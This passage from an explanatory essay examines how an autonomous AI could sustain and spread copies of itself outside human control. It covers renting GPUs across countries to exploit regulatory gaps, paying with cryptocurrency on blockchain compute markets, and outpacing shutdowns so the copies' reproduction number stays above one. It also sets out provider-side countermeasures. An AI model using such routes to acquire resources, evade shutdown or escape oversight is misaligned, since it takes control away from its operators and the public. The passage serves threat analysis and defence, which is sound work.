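National rules also leave gaps between countries. The 2024 proposal would bind American providers and their foreign resellers, but not a foreign company that rents out its own servers. An AI can choose among providers worldwide and needs only one to accept it. Palisade's researchers rented servers in four countries for their longest chain. A strict rule in one country would still reduce the number of GPUs available to an AI, especially if that country's companies own many of them.

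### GPU markets that accept cryptocurrency

An AI can hold cryptocurrency without a bank, because whoever has the secret key to a wallet controls the money in it. *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts* (2025) argues that having access to cryptocurrency is almost the same as being able to gain resources, since an AI could use it to buy virtual machines for copies of itself.

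Supporters of independent AI agents want to make such purchases easier. *The Agent Economy* (2026) proposes a market in which owners of GPUs list their hardware and prices on a blockchain, a public record that no single company controls. Agents would bid from their own wallets, and programs called smart contracts would assign the hardware and handle payment. The market is meant to free agents from cloud providers that require human payment methods. If it worked as intended, it would remove the step that every model failed in RepliBench.

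A provider that accepts cryptocurrency can still verify who is paying, limit new accounts and close suspicious ones. Even a well-funded agent stops running if the owner of its server shuts it down. Qu and colleagues regard this dependence on a particular server or account as the main weak point of an agent that has money but hasn't yet spread to other machines.

They think an agent could overcome it by spreading over several providers and countries. Its line of copies would then survive as long as new copies started faster than existing ones were shut down, that is, as long as the reproduction number stayed above one. To slow the copies down without having to catch every one, Qu and colleagues suggest that providers watch for unusual patterns of automated purchases, add costs or delays to fully automated sign-ups, and require proof that a human is involved where the stakes are high.

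Qu and colleagues also argue that control by cloud companies and governments would affect how common self-supporting agents are, but not whether they exist. They are probably right that such control can't prevent every case. But how common the agents are matters a great deal for replication, because a few dozen copies renting computers from careless sellers are a much smaller problem than a population that can expand into the large commercial clouds.

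The number of GPUs on markets with few checks therefore also limits how many copies can run. If such a market had 1,000 suitable GPUs (an invented figure), it could hold at most 500 complete copies of Qwen3.5-122B-A10B. It could hold around 10,000 copies of a smaller model if about ten shared each GPU, as with the Toronto worm. The copies would also raise the rent by bidding against human customers and one another. An AI that had filled the market would have to earn more to keep the same machines, persuade a stricter provider to accept it, or go back to breaking into servers.
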